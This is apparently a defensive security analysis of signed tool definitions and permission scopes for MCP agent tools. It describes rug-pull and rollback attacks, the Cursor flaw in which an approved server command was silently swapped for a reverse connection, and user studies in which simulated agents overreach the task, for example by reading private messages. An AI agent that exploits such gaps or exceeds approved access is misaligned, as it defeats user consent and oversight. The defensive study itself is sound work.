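The prompt can now show that the Meeting Summariser also requests permission to send mail in the user's name. If the user agrees, the client adds `mail.send` to A and the host application may request a token that includes it. If the user refuses, A stays unchanged and the host application must not request the scope. The existing token still permits reading, so the user may be able to keep the old summaries if the updated server still accepts calls in the old format. This resolves case 1, as long as the host application requests only scopes in A.

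The pseudo-code passes the whole new definition to the prompt without calculating this difference. *ETDI Rug Poisoning Protection* advises users to review permission changes before reapproving a tool, which is much easier if the client lists the changes separately.

Each new definition has to be compared with A, not with the previous definition. Suppose the user refuses version 1.1.0, and the provider then publishes version 1.2.0 with the same three scopes. Comparing 1.2.0 with 1.1.0 would show no new scopes, but comparing it with A would show that `mail.send` still lacks approval.

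### When scope labels mislead

The scope test compares labels as text, and the pseudo-code has no rule for labels that overlap or change meaning.

Suppose the mail service offers a scope called `mail.full`, which covers reading, sending and deleting. If the user approved `mail.full` and the provider later requests only `mail.read`, the test reports an added scope even though the tool would have less access. The client could avoid this by expanding each set first. If E(X) is all the access that the scopes in X imply, the test becomes E(D_new) ⊆ E(A). The client needs a table of which scopes include which others to do this, and OAuth doesn't define one, so it would have to come from the authorization server. Without the table, the client errs safely by asking one unnecessary question. A change from `mail.read` to `mail.full` triggers the test either way, but the prompt should list sending and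 deleting mail as new access.

A renamed scope causes a similar false alarm. If the mail service replaces `mail.read` with `messages.read`, the client doesn't recognize the new name and asks the user about access they have already allowed. The authorization server's table could list the old and new names as equivalent. The client shouldn't accept such a list from the tool's provider, who could describe `mail.send` as the new name for `mail.read`.

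The test fails when the service that holds the data widens the meaning of a scope. If `mail.read` used to cover only message text and now covers attachments too, the definition, its hash and both sets of scopes stay the same, so comparing definitions cannot reveal the change. The mail service could prevent the problem by creating a separate scope for attachments, or the authorization server could ask users for consent again.

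A scope can also disappear and come back. Suppose version 1.1.0 drops `mail.read` and version 1.2.0 restores it a year later. If the client left `mail.read` in A when the provider dropped it, the scope returns without a prompt, perhaps long after the user assumed the tool had stopped reading their mail. It is safer to remove the scope from A when the client accepts version 1.1.0. ETDI's client does this in effect, because it replaces the stored permissions each time it accepts a definition. A client that skips the prompt for updates that add no scopes should still update its record.

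### Rollback to an older version

When an intruder restores version 1.0.0 with its genuine signature, the scope test will usually pass because older versions tend to request fewer permissions. The risk is that the older version has a flaw that the provider has since fixed.

*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents real server releases where such a rollback would be harmful. When a call leaves out the `private` field, version 1.4.0 of GitHub's MCP server creates a private repository, while version 1.3.0 creates a public one. An agent that relied on the newer default could expose a project if its call reached the older server. In read-only mode, version 0.22.2 of the database tool DBHub runs a call that changes data, while version 0.22.6 rejects it. Rolling back to the earlier release removes this protection without adding a permission.

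ETDI leaves the handling of older versions to policy, and its pseudo-code is dangerous if that policy is only to warn. After the warning, the client stores the older version as the approved one without asking the user or comparing hashes or scopes. A dishonest provider could write a new definition that includes `mail.send`, label it version 0.9.0 and sign it, and the client would record all three scopes as approved. Bhatt and colleagues present the code as a simplified sketch, and blocking older versions closes the gap, but a developer who copied the sketch unchanged could recreate case 1.

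A safer client would store the highest version it has accepted, separately from the current approval, and reject anything lower unless the user or an administrator deliberately chose to go back. A provider could withdraw a faulty version 1.1.0 by republishing the old definition as 1.1.1. The client has to compare versions number by number, because a plain text comparison puts 1.10.0 before 1.9.0.

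A newly installed client has no record to check, so an attacker could still give it an old version of the definition. An expiry date inside the signed definition would limit how long an attacker could do this. Neither the record nor the expiry date helps if the server runs old code while presenting a current definition.

### Asking about every change or only about new access

ETDI's client could prompt the user only when D_new \ A is not empty, rather than for every new version. This would reduce the number of prompts but allow other changes without a prompt. Standard tool definitions have no scope field, so there are no measurements of how many prompts this would avoid. The closest evidence is from *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), which applies a similar test to the inputs a tool accepts.

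Some inputs carry authority because they determine what a tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs. For example, version 0.1.35 of Desktop Commander added a `shell` argument to the tool that runs commands, which lets the agent choose the program that interprets each command. Every old call still worked, but a rule written for commands in one shell no longer described what the tool could run.

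Under their rule, an approval remains valid after an update only if π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]. Here S and S′ are the old and new input schemas, K is the set of inputs that may carry authority, and π_K gives the combinations of values that a schema allows for those inputs. By default, K contains every input, so a provider can't evade the rule by giving a dangerous field a harmless name.

Ameur and colleagues tried this rule and three simpler ones on 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers from January 2025 to September 2026. They counted how often each rule would ask for approval of an existing tool again:

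| When the client asks again | Requests |
|---|---|
| Any change to the definition | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| The new schema may allow more than the old one | 645 |
| The new schema may reject calls that used to work | 617 |

Of the 2,004 requests under the strictest rule, 807 came from changes to descriptions or titles alone. The last rule triggers the fewest requests but tests for the wrong thing, since it silently accepted 412 changes that allowed new inputs. The researchers judged that at least 76 of the changes that kept old calls working added or widened an input that carried authority. The automatically detected cases came from only six servers, so the study shows that such changes happen but not how common they are. The study also had no users, so it is unknown how many of the 645 requests people would have found unnecessary.

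A rule based only on scopes would probably trigger even fewer prompts, because a provider can add many inputs without needing a new scope. But it would miss a new `recipients` field in a tool that already had permission to send mail. It would also miss hidden instructions in a rewritten description, as would the SchemaCaps rule, which ignores descriptions. Pinning the whole definition catches both changes, but it triggers many more prompts, which people may start to accept without reading.

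A sensible compromise is to interrupt the user for an added scope, a new signer or a new server address, and to hold other changes for an automated scan or an administrator's review. ChatGPT's business workspaces already use administrator review. According to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT keeps a "frozen" snapshot of the tools and inputs an administrator has approved, and a developer's later changes don't take effect until an administrator publishes them. The administrator sees a comparison of the old and new versions of existing actions, and new actions are off by default. However, administrators aren't notified when an app needs review, and until they publish the changes, calls may fail if the server no longer matches the snapshot.

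Some developers prefer the strict rule. The documentation page *tool definition pinning* describes an open-source adapter that can warn about or block any changed description or input schema, and any added or removed tool, without judging whether the change is harmless. A proposal called SEP-1766 would require every MCP server to publish a SHA-256 hash for each tool. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) listed the proposal as still open on 1 May 2026, and the tool schema in the July revision has no hash field.

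### The Cursor flaw

In July 2025, researchers at Check Point found that the code editor Cursor tied a user's approval of an MCP server to the server's name. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how a software project could include a file listing the MCP servers for Cursor to start. Each entry in the file had a name, a command to run on the user's machine and optional arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared, then trusted any entry with the same name, even if the command and arguments had changed.

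This allowed an attack on teams that shared a project. An attacker with write access added an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints text, and waited for a colleague to approve it. The attacker then replaced the command with one that opened a connection from the colleague's machine to the attacker's. Cursor ran the new command without a prompt each time the colleague opened the project. *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), an entry in the database of INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists Cursor versions 1.2.4 and earlier as affected.

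Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a prompt that the user must accept or reject.

The flaw concerned the instructions for starting a server, not a tool definition. The fix stopped the silent swap by tying approval to the entry's content, without using signatures. However, checking the entry's text can't by itself detect a change in a separate file that the command runs. In one of Check Point's demonstrations, the command started a script called `shell.bat`. If an attacker got approval for a harmless script and later edited only the script, the entry would stay the same.

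### How often definitions change and which clients ask again

Tool definitions change often enough that the choice of rule matters. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traced 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and withdrawn another 22.1%.

Two other studies use the official MCP registry, a public directory where developers list their servers. The registry doesn't record tool definitions, so both studies measure only what servers advertise there. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, compared successive versions of 8,900 servers and found that 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or web address. Among those that changed, the median server did so on the day it was first published. The study found that 40.6% of the servers had silent changes, in which the description or destination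 changed but the identifiers stayed the same. Because these changes came with new published versions, an ETDI client would prompt the user about them if the provider also raised the version number in the signed definition.

The most worrying group in Kraishan's data is the 370 servers (4.2%) that moved to a different web host under the same registry name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. If the signed definition includes the server's address, as the Meeting Summariser's declaration does, the provider has to sign the new address and the client can detect the move.

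*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports slower change in the registry over 89 days. About 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and only 3.3% changed their description. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes. These figures are lower partly because Bharti includes servers that never published a second version and uses a shorter period. Because a few servers produce most of the changes, users of most servers would probably rarely see a prompt, while users of those few would see many.

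Few clients seem to prompt for approval again when a tool's definition changes. Ameur and colleagues built a test server that changed one of its tools mid-session, adding a field for an external URL but keeping the name and description. They ran four products against it, read the source code of a fifth and relied on documentation for three more. None of the six products whose behaviour they could determine prompted for new approval. VS Code, for instance, derives a tool's identifier from its name, so earlier approvals still apply after the change. The Vercel AI SDK can report changed definitions, but only if a developer turns the feature on. The security scanner mcp-scan hashed only the description, so it missed the new field.

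The two undetermined products were Claude Desktop and Cursor. Cursor's documentation describes a list of tools allowed by name but doesn't explain what happens when a definition changes, so the 2025 fix for its configuration file may not extend to tool definitions.

Many programs have no approval to renew when a definition changes. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) examined 41 host applications and developer kits and found that 32, including all 16 developer kits and 16 of the 25 applications, had no approval step for ordinary MCP calls in their default setup. Only seven of the 41 prompted the user before ordinary calls. In the other programs, a client that detected `mail.send` on a new list would first need a way to ask the user for approval.

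## What phones and browser extensions show about permission prompts

When a client detects `mail.send` on the Meeting Summariser's new list and asks the user about it, the question protects the user only if somebody makes a real decision. Android phones offer the longest record of how people respond to declared permissions, and that record is less encouraging than Bhatt and colleagues suggest when they compare ETDI to the permission systems of Android and iOS.

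### How Android handled added permissions

Every Android app includes a manifest, a file listing the permissions the app needs, such as reading contacts or sending text messages. The developer signs the app with a key that no central authority has to vouch for. Since Android 7, the signature has covered the whole package, including the manifest, and any modification invalidates it, according to the Android Open Source Project. Developers often add a second signature in an older format for older phones. If an attacker removes the newer signature, recent phones reject the app because the older one records that both should be there.

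This signature covers more than a signature on a tool definition does, because the package also contains the program that runs on the phone. A developer has to sign a new version to change that program, whereas the provider in case 3 can change its program without signing again.

Until 2015, Android users saw an app's permissions when they installed it and had to accept them all or cancel. If an update requested more permissions, the phone did not install it automatically. ETDI proposes much the same rule for tools.

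In June 2014 Google relaxed the rule by sorting permissions into groups. Once a user had accepted one permission in a group, an update could add others from it without a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Android’s New App Permissions Setup Raises Red Flags* gives the example of an update that could let an app send text messages when the user had only allowed it to read them. The Hacker News (2014) warned that malicious developers could use this to collect dangerous permissions through automatic updates. Marc Rogers, a researcher at the security firm Lookout, told SecurityWeek that Google hoped the change would solve the problem of apps not updating themselves. If a host application showed its users a single "Mail" permission covering both `mail.read` and `mail.send`, case 1 would pass without a prompt in the same way.

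Since Android 6, released in 2015, an app must request each "dangerous" permission, such as reading the calendar, while it is running. The developer still lists every permission in the manifest. The Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions* explains that requesting permissions this way gives users more context and encourages developers to show why an app needs the access. Users can also refuse one permission and keep the app. OutSystems, quoting Google's developer guide, gives the example of a user who lets a camera app use the camera but not the phone's location. Users can withdraw a permission later in the settings (Android Developers Blog, 2015).

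An app can't obtain a permission that its manifest leaves out, but listing a permission no longer grants it. Google had to tell developers to stop assuming that a running app holds every permission it declares. In the notation used for the Meeting Summariser, G can be smaller than D but not larger.

### Declaring too much at the start

Under the old rule on updates, adding a permission later would stop an app from updating automatically, so developers had a reason to list permissions they didn't yet need. Felt, Chin and colleagues (2011), in *Android Permissions Demystified*, noted this incentive and measured how many apps declared more permissions than they needed. They modified Android 2.2 to log its permission checks and ran thousands of its functions to learn which permissions each one needed. They then built Stowaway, a tool that compares the functions an app uses with the permissions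 in its manifest.

Stowaway flagged 323 of 900 apps (35.8%) as requesting at least one permission they did not need. The researchers checked a separate sample of 40 apps by hand and confirmed 17 of the tool's 18 warnings. Of the flagged apps whose code Stowaway could analyse fully, 56% requested one unneeded permission and 94% requested four or fewer.

Felt and colleagues attributed many of the unnecessary permission requests to developers' confusion. Android's documentation listed permission requirements for only 78 functions, but their tests found 1,259 functions that required permissions. Of the apps that requested the camera permission unnecessarily, 81% opened the phone's own camera app, which already had the permission. The developer of a meeting tool could make the same mistake by listing `mail.send` when the tool only opens a draft in the user's mail program for the user to send.

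ETDI recreates the incentive to declare more permissions than a tool needs. A provider that lists `mail.send` in version 1.0.0, before any feature uses it, gets approval once and never triggers the prompt in case 1. Excess scopes are also harder to find than excess Android permissions, because researchers can't inspect the code on a tool server the way Felt and colleagues inspected app packages. The mail service could detect that the tool never sends anything, but the user's host application could not.

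### Chrome's rule for extension updates

Chrome extensions also declare their permissions and update automatically. If an update adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permission, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*.

Chrome doesn't disable an extension every time an update adds a permission. A reply in the developer forum thread *Manifest 3 Permissions on Update* explains that developers can safely add permissions that carry no warning, such as `alarms`. Some warnings also disappear when permissions are combined. Google's example is `tabs`, which shows no warning if the extension also requests access to all web addresses. In another thread, *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (Idrees and Dunk, 2025), Dunk, who works on Chrome extensions at Google, says that disabling is generally linked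 to an increase in the level of access, and that the logic is complicated. Chrome therefore compares what the permissions allow and not just their names, which is possible because Google defines all of them.

The rule can cause developers to lose users. Maddock, in *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, describes an update that added the ability to change settings for things like cookies, the camera and the microphone. Chrome disabled the extension and asked users to approve the change, and 50,000 of them left within a few days, compared with about 700 uninstalls on an average day. It's unclear how many users weighed the request and refused, and how many were just alarmed or annoyed. Either way, a developer who hears this story has a good reason to request every permission in the first version.

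Chrome's rule can fail when control of an extension changes. Suppose a company buys an extension that can already read every page the user visits, or a thief takes over the developer's account. The new controller can publish an update that copies those pages to an outside server. The update needs no additional permission, so Chrome's permission check does not disable the extension. This is case 3 in a browser, and it is possible because users had already approved broad access.

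### Prompts that few people read

The 2012 study *Android Permissions*, by Felt, Ha and colleagues, measured how users responded to Android's installation screen at the time. Most of them ignored or misunderstood it. Bhatt and colleagues cite the study for the claim that clarity, minimal friction and explicit consent significantly improve people's security behaviour, but it did not test that claim.

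Researchers surveyed 308 Android users online and interviewed 25 others in person. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. To check this, the researchers watched the interview participants install a coupon app on their own phones. Four of 24 looked at the permissions, and ten didn't know the screen listed any.

Understanding was worse, with only 8 of 302 survey respondents (2.6%) answering all three of their multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. Each interview participant read out the permissions of an app they used and then said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge. Nine of 25 were right, which is no better than guessing. Four of the apps had permission to send texts, but three of the participants who used them said the apps couldn't.

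Some of the confusion came from the wording. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money", and almost as many respondents thought the permission allowed credit card charges as knew it allowed calls. Three interview participants said they used to read the permissions but had stopped. Felt and colleagues suspected warning fatigue, since about 90% of apps showed warnings. They recommended dropping warnings about low-risk permissions and describing what could go wrong instead of naming the resource.

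Even people who read an app's permissions carefully at installation can't foresee when the app will use them. For *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) gave 36 people modified phones for a week and logged 27 million requests for protected resources. About 75% came when the user had no sign that the app was running, mostly because the screen was off. The researchers then showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had used a sensitive permission. Participants said they would have blocked 35% of these 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 would have blocked at least one. Their most common reason was that the access was unrelated to the app's purpose.

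Apps requested the sensitive permissions 213 times an hour per person, which was too often to ask the user every time. Wijesekera and colleagues also rejected asking only the first time, because a user who allows access while using an app may not expect it to continue in the background. A follow-up, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), proposes using a machine-learning model to infer when the circumstances have changed and prompting the user again only then. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) applies the idea of automatic decisions to agents, starting with a user study of what influences people's choices.

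### Consent prompts in AI agents

The Android studies used phones from 2014 or earlier, and Google has since replaced the screens they tested. But recent work on agents finds similar habits. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 AI agent users, only three said they read consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The study also tested a system that reuses an earlier approval when a new call stays within the same limits. The system allowed 41.9% of calls without a prompt, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it.

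*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Incident reports can't show how often users catch a problem, so these numbers don't give a failure rate for prompts.

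*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment, with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each person supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond the task. One group approved or denied every action. A second decided only on actions that a language model had flagged. The third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

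| Who decides | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the user was asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| User, for actions a model flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| User's own rules, with prompts for "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were prompted about. These included 24 of the 56 actions that they had earlier said the agent should never take. People in all three groups reported a high sense of control.

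Some approvals in this experiment were not mistakes. In the first group, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many of them may have wanted even though the task didn't include it. Participants also had no real money or mail at stake. Yan added some people to the third group after random assignment ended, but the result was similar without them.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried five products from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. They found that the products often made users choose between frequent prompts and automatic model review that was hard to inspect or control. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action covered by a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. In its agent mode, they found no way to set permissions for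 the remote browser.

### What carries over to agent tools

The best part of Chrome's design is that new access stays off unless the user approves it. An MCP client can do the same without disabling the whole Meeting Summariser when a user refuses `mail.send`. Providers would then risk less by declaring new permissions honestly in an update, and would have less reason to declare everything at the start. The client could improve on this by following Android 6, treating the declaration as a limit and asking about `mail.send` when the user first wants to mail the notes. The purpose of the request would then be obvious, and users who never mail notes would never have to decide.

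Defenders of re-approval can argue that the old prompts failed because they showed too much. A prompt that showed only the added access would follow both of Felt and colleagues' recommendations, by reducing the number of warnings and explaining the risk more plainly. This should help, but the results from Yan's second group are a reason to expect only a modest improvement. The model flagged all seven overreaching actions and eliminated eight other prompts, yet participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. The session took about 11 minutes, which is too short to measure fatigue, so fewer prompts might help more over months of use.

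Agents can also combine permissions from different tools, and a list of the scopes added by one tool won't show what the combination allows. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of tools. A user might let the Meeting Summariser read mail and let a separate tool post to a public website. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they allow the agent to publish something from the user's mailbox. The user may not be watching when this happens, much as Wijesekera's participants usually weren't using the apps that requested their data.

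Permission names are also hard to understand. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, and most people misunderstood them even though one company defined them all and wrote the warnings. With OAuth, each service names its own scopes, so a host application may have to explain labels from dozens of companies. Broad labels describe consequences poorly. Yan had people label what 120 MCP tools could do, then tried to reproduce those labels by giving each tool a general read, write or admin scope. The results exactly matched the labeled actions for only 16.7% of the tools. A language model that read the tools' descriptions got 69% right on the 100 tools not used to refine its instructions. However, in a simulation of rules that banned one kind of action, it failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rules should have blocked. The authorization server is probably a better source for a prompt's wording, because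 it has the information about what each of its scopes permits.

In a company, the prompt can go to an administrator instead, either in the host application, as in ChatGPT's business workspaces, or through the company's identity provider. The Android research offers some support for this. Five of the 25 people Felt and colleagues interviewed knew about permissions and could explain most of them, and the researchers hoped that such people would protect others by writing reviews. An administrator has more authority to protect others, and has time to test version 1.1.0 before anyone else uses it. But one careless approval applies to the whole company, and an administrator who has to review hundreds of tools could tire of prompts too. None of these studies tested administrators, and home users don't have one.

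Something has to enforce a permission decision, whoever makes it. On a phone, the operating system both shows the prompt and blocks access if the user refuses. In MCP, separate programs do these jobs, so a refusal in the host application has no effect unless it also limits the scopes in the token.

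## Making declared scopes limit access tokens

If the user refuses `mail.send` only in the host application, the authorization server can still issue a token with that scope, and the mail service will accept it. A declaration limits access only if some program refuses to request, issue or accept a token with scopes it doesn't list.

### The attestation token and the access token

In the OAuth version of ETDI, an identity provider (a service that confirms who people and programs are) issues an attestation token for the tool. This token is separate from the user's access token, but the two are easy to confuse because both can be signed OAuth tokens that list scopes.

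| | Attestation token | Access token |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The tool's provider | The client in the host application |
| What it describes | The tool's identity, version and declared scopes (D) | The access the client has been given (G) |
| Who checks it | The client, before offering the tool | The resource server, at every request |
| What `mail.read` means on it | The tool says it needs to read mail | The holder can read mail |

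Bhatt and colleagues make this distinction. In their account, the host application obtains an access token for the user and sends it with the call, and the tool checks that the user may use the service. The design document, *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, is less clear. It describes the scopes on the attestation token as "granted" for a version of the tool, although no user has granted anything when the identity provider issues the token.

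Confusing the two tokens could also create a security flaw. Suppose one identity provider signs both kinds, and a mail service checks only the signature and the scopes. The tool's provider could then present its attestation token as an access token. To prevent this, the mail service should also check that the token names a user and that the issuer made it for the mail service.

### How OAuth-enhanced ETDI works

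The process has seven steps:

1. The tool's provider registers with the identity provider as an OAuth client and receives credentials.
2. The provider requests a token for version 1.0.0 of its tool. The identity provider checks that this provider may publish the tool, then issues a signed token with the tool's identifier, version and scopes. The token contains the definition or points to a stored copy.
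3. The tool server sends the token to the client when the client looks for tools.
4. The client checks the signature and confirms that it trusts the issuer.
5. The user approves the tool, and the client stores the version and scopes.
6. For version 1.1.0, the provider obtains a new token that also lists `mail.send`. The client compares it with the stored record and asks the user again.
7. If someone steals the provider's credentials or the tool proves malicious, the identity provider revokes the tokens or the provider's registration.

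The client now needs the keys of a few identity providers instead of one key for every tool provider. But the identity provider mainly confirms who published the tool. In the design document's diagram, it issues a token for the new version, with updated scopes, as soon as the tool provider requests it. The design doesn't require the identity provider to judge whether a meeting tool needs to send mail.

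A token that only points to a stored definition should also include the definition's hash. Otherwise, whoever controls the stored copy could change the definition without needing a new token.

The same diagram shows the identity provider checking a token "against actual behavior" and reporting a scope violation. An identity provider can't do this on its own, because calls to the tool don't pass through it. The accompanying text makes the more qualified claim that the client or identity provider could catch a violation if it can compare the operation with the token's scopes.

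As with MCPS passports, a client that doesn't check for revocation may keep accepting a revoked attestation token until it expires. Checking with the identity provider each time would solve this, but it would give the provider a record of which tools people use. Revoking the attestation token doesn't revoke the user's access token, so the host application would also have to stop using the access token and ask the authorization server to revoke it.

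### A rule for the user's token

Let U be the set of scopes that match what the user's own account may do. A system that binds tokens to declarations should then enforce this rule:

```text
G ⊆ D ∩ A ∩ U
```

The token may carry a scope only if the current signed definition lists it, the user or an administrator has approved it, and the user's account has the right it grants. A call succeeds only if the token carries every scope the call needs (R ⊆ G).

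Suppose the user's account can read the calendar and both read and send mail. The rule then gives these limits for the Meeting Summariser:

| Situation | Declared (D) | Approved (A) | Most the token may carry (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0.0, after approval | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` |
| Case 1, before the user decides | `calendar.read`, `mail.read`, `mail.send` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` |
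| Case 1, after the user agrees | `calendar.read`, `mail.read`, `mail.send` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read`, `mail.send` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read`, `mail.send` |
| Case 2, the server asks for `mail.send` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` |
| Case 3, new code copies the mail | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` | `calendar.read`, `mail.read` |

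The rule adds the most protection in case 2. Even if the user clicks through a consent page for `mail.send`, the token can't include that scope because it isn't in D. The provider first has to sign a new version of the declaration that lists it. In case 3, the token complies with the rule throughout, so the rule gives no protection.

Because users normally approve only scopes that a definition lists, D usually adds no limit beyond A until the list shrinks. If version 1.2.0 drops `mail.read`, the limit falls to `calendar.read` even if the client has not yet updated A. U matters when an employer withdraws a right from the user's account after the user has approved the tool.

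An existing token keeps its scopes when D, A or U shrinks, so the client has to replace it. Many clients also hold a refresh token, which lasts longer and lets them get new access tokens without involving the user. Under Hardt's OAuth standard, a refresh may not add any scope that the user did not originally grant, so a client with permission only to read must start a new authorization to get `mail.send`. But a refresh request that names no scopes counts as a request for every scope in the original grant. After the user withdraws `mail.read`, the client must either name only the remaining scopes at every refresh or have the old grant revoked.

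### Who enforces the rule

The client can enforce the rule without changes to anyone else's software by requesting only scopes that are both declared and approved (D ∩ A). Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) authorization specification, a client starts with the scopes that the server names when it first refuses a request. If the server names none, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. A client that follows the rule would depart from this procedure by removing any undeclared or unapproved scopes before sending its authorization request.

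The drawback is that the client enforces its own limits. A faulty or compromised host application can still request `mail.send`, and an authorization server with no copy of the declaration may grant it. The client also has no control over the separate credential that the tool server uses to reach the mailbox.

The authorization server can stop a faulty client by refusing to issue a token that exceeds the declared scopes. It can check the user's rights and record the user's consent, but it also needs the declaration. The client could send the attestation token with its request, although Bhatt and colleagues don't describe this step. The authorization server should collect the user's approval on its own page, because a compromised host application could falsely report that the user had approved.

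MCP allows the provider to host the authorization server together with the tool server, and a dishonest provider could then issue any token it liked for its own tools. It can't issue tokens for the mail service, because another company runs that service's authorization server.

The resource server receives every request and can reject those whose token lacks a required scope. In MCP, the resource server is the tool server, which belongs to the provider. Its checks can stop an agent from exceeding its token's scopes, but they can't protect the user from the provider. The mail service is also a resource server and checks the tool server's own credential, so it can stop the Meeting Summariser from sending mail if that credential only permits reading.

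| Who enforces the limit | What it prevents | Who can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Requests for undeclared or unapproved scopes | A compromised host application, or a tool server using its own credential |
| Authorization server | Tokens that exceed the limit, even for a faulty client | Whoever controls the authorization server |
| Tool server | Calls whose token lacks a required scope | The provider, or an intruder on the server |
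| Mail service | Mailbox requests beyond the credential's scopes | A provider that has obtained a wider credential |

For the Meeting Summariser, the mail service's authorization server is the best place to enforce the rule, because neither the host application nor the provider controls it. The client should still check, since it can show the user which tool requested the scope and why the request failed.

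### One token for all the tools on a server

The rule applies to one tool, but MCP tokens apply to a whole server. When the client requests a token, it must name the server it will use the token with. The request has no field for a tool's name.

Suppose the provider adds a second tool to the same server. Follow-up Mailer declares `mail.send`, and the user approves it. The client will probably hold one token with all three scopes and attach it to calls to either tool. The Meeting Summariser's calls now carry `mail.send`, which its definition doesn't list. If D₁ and A₁ belong to the Meeting Summariser and D₂ and A₂ to Follow-up Mailer, the shared token can carry:

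```text
G = ((D₁ ∩ A₁) ∪ (D₂ ∩ A₂)) ∩ U
```

The limit on the Meeting Summariser no longer applies, even though both declarations are accurate and both approvals are genuine. The tool server could check each call against its own list for that tool, but the user would have to trust the provider to do so.

One remedy is to give each tool its own server address, such as `https://tools.notes.example/summariser`, and its own token, which the authorization server marks as valid only at that address. This is called audience restriction. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, RFC 8707) defines the parameter that a client uses to name the server. It recommends including the path in the address when one host serves several customers, so that one customer can't use a token at another's part of the service. Providers could separate tools in the same way.

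This would require more connections and tokens, and perhaps more consent pages. It would also go against the usual practice, since Campbell and colleagues advise clients to use an API's base address so that one token works at all its endpoints.

Audience restriction limits only which servers accept a token. If a token names two servers and two scopes, both scopes apply at both servers. A user who wanted a tool to read the calendar and send mail might also let it read mail and send calendar invitations. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name only one server per token. Even then, the refresh token covers the full original grant, so anyone who steals it and can use it as the client could obtain access tokens for every server in that grant.

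MCP clients must send the `resource` parameter even if the authorization server doesn't support it, so a client may not be able to tell whether the token was restricted to the intended server. The draft *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness and Hanson, 2026) would have the authorization server identify the intended server in its reply.

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, specifies another remedy. A client sends the authorization server a token it already holds and requests another, naming the scopes and destination it wants. The host application could exchange its three-scope token for one with only the two reading scopes before it calls the Meeting Summariser. The tool server could also exchange the token it receives for one that works at the mail service, provided the mail service's authorization server accepts such exchanges.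 The new token can record both the user and the program acting for them.

Token exchange adds a request to the authorization server, and the server has to support exchange and decide which ones to allow. The original token normally stays valid, so anyone who steals it still gets all three scopes. Revoking it doesn't necessarily revoke the new token. The authorization server should check which client is making the request, because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could exchange it for others.

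Narrower tokens help most against mistakes by the agent. They don't stop a dishonest provider from sharing access between two tools it runs, because the provider receives the wider token each time the user runs Follow-up Mailer. It could keep that token and use it for Meeting Summariser until it expires. Separate server addresses have the same weakness if one company runs both servers.

### Signed metadata in existing OAuth standards

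OAuth already has two kinds of signed description, one for clients and one for resource servers. The one for clients is called a software statement. *OAuth 2.0 Dynamic Client Registration Protocol* (RFC 7591), by Richer, Jones and colleagues, describes how a program can register itself with an authorization server by sending information such as its name and web address. A dishonest program could invent these details. According to an IETF draft of the standard, a program can instead present a signed software statement, in which the developer or a third party vouches for the information.

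A software statement can list the scopes that the client may request, which makes it the closest OAuth equivalent of a signed permission declaration. In MCP, though, the client belongs to the host application, so the statement would describe a program such as a code editor rather than the Meeting Summariser.

Software statements are better suited to the next step, where the Meeting Summariser's server is itself a client of the mail service. An independent directory could sign a statement that limits this server to `calendar.read` and `mail.read`, and the mail service's authorization server could refuse to grant it any other scope. The Summariser's provider would then need a new statement to obtain `mail.send`.

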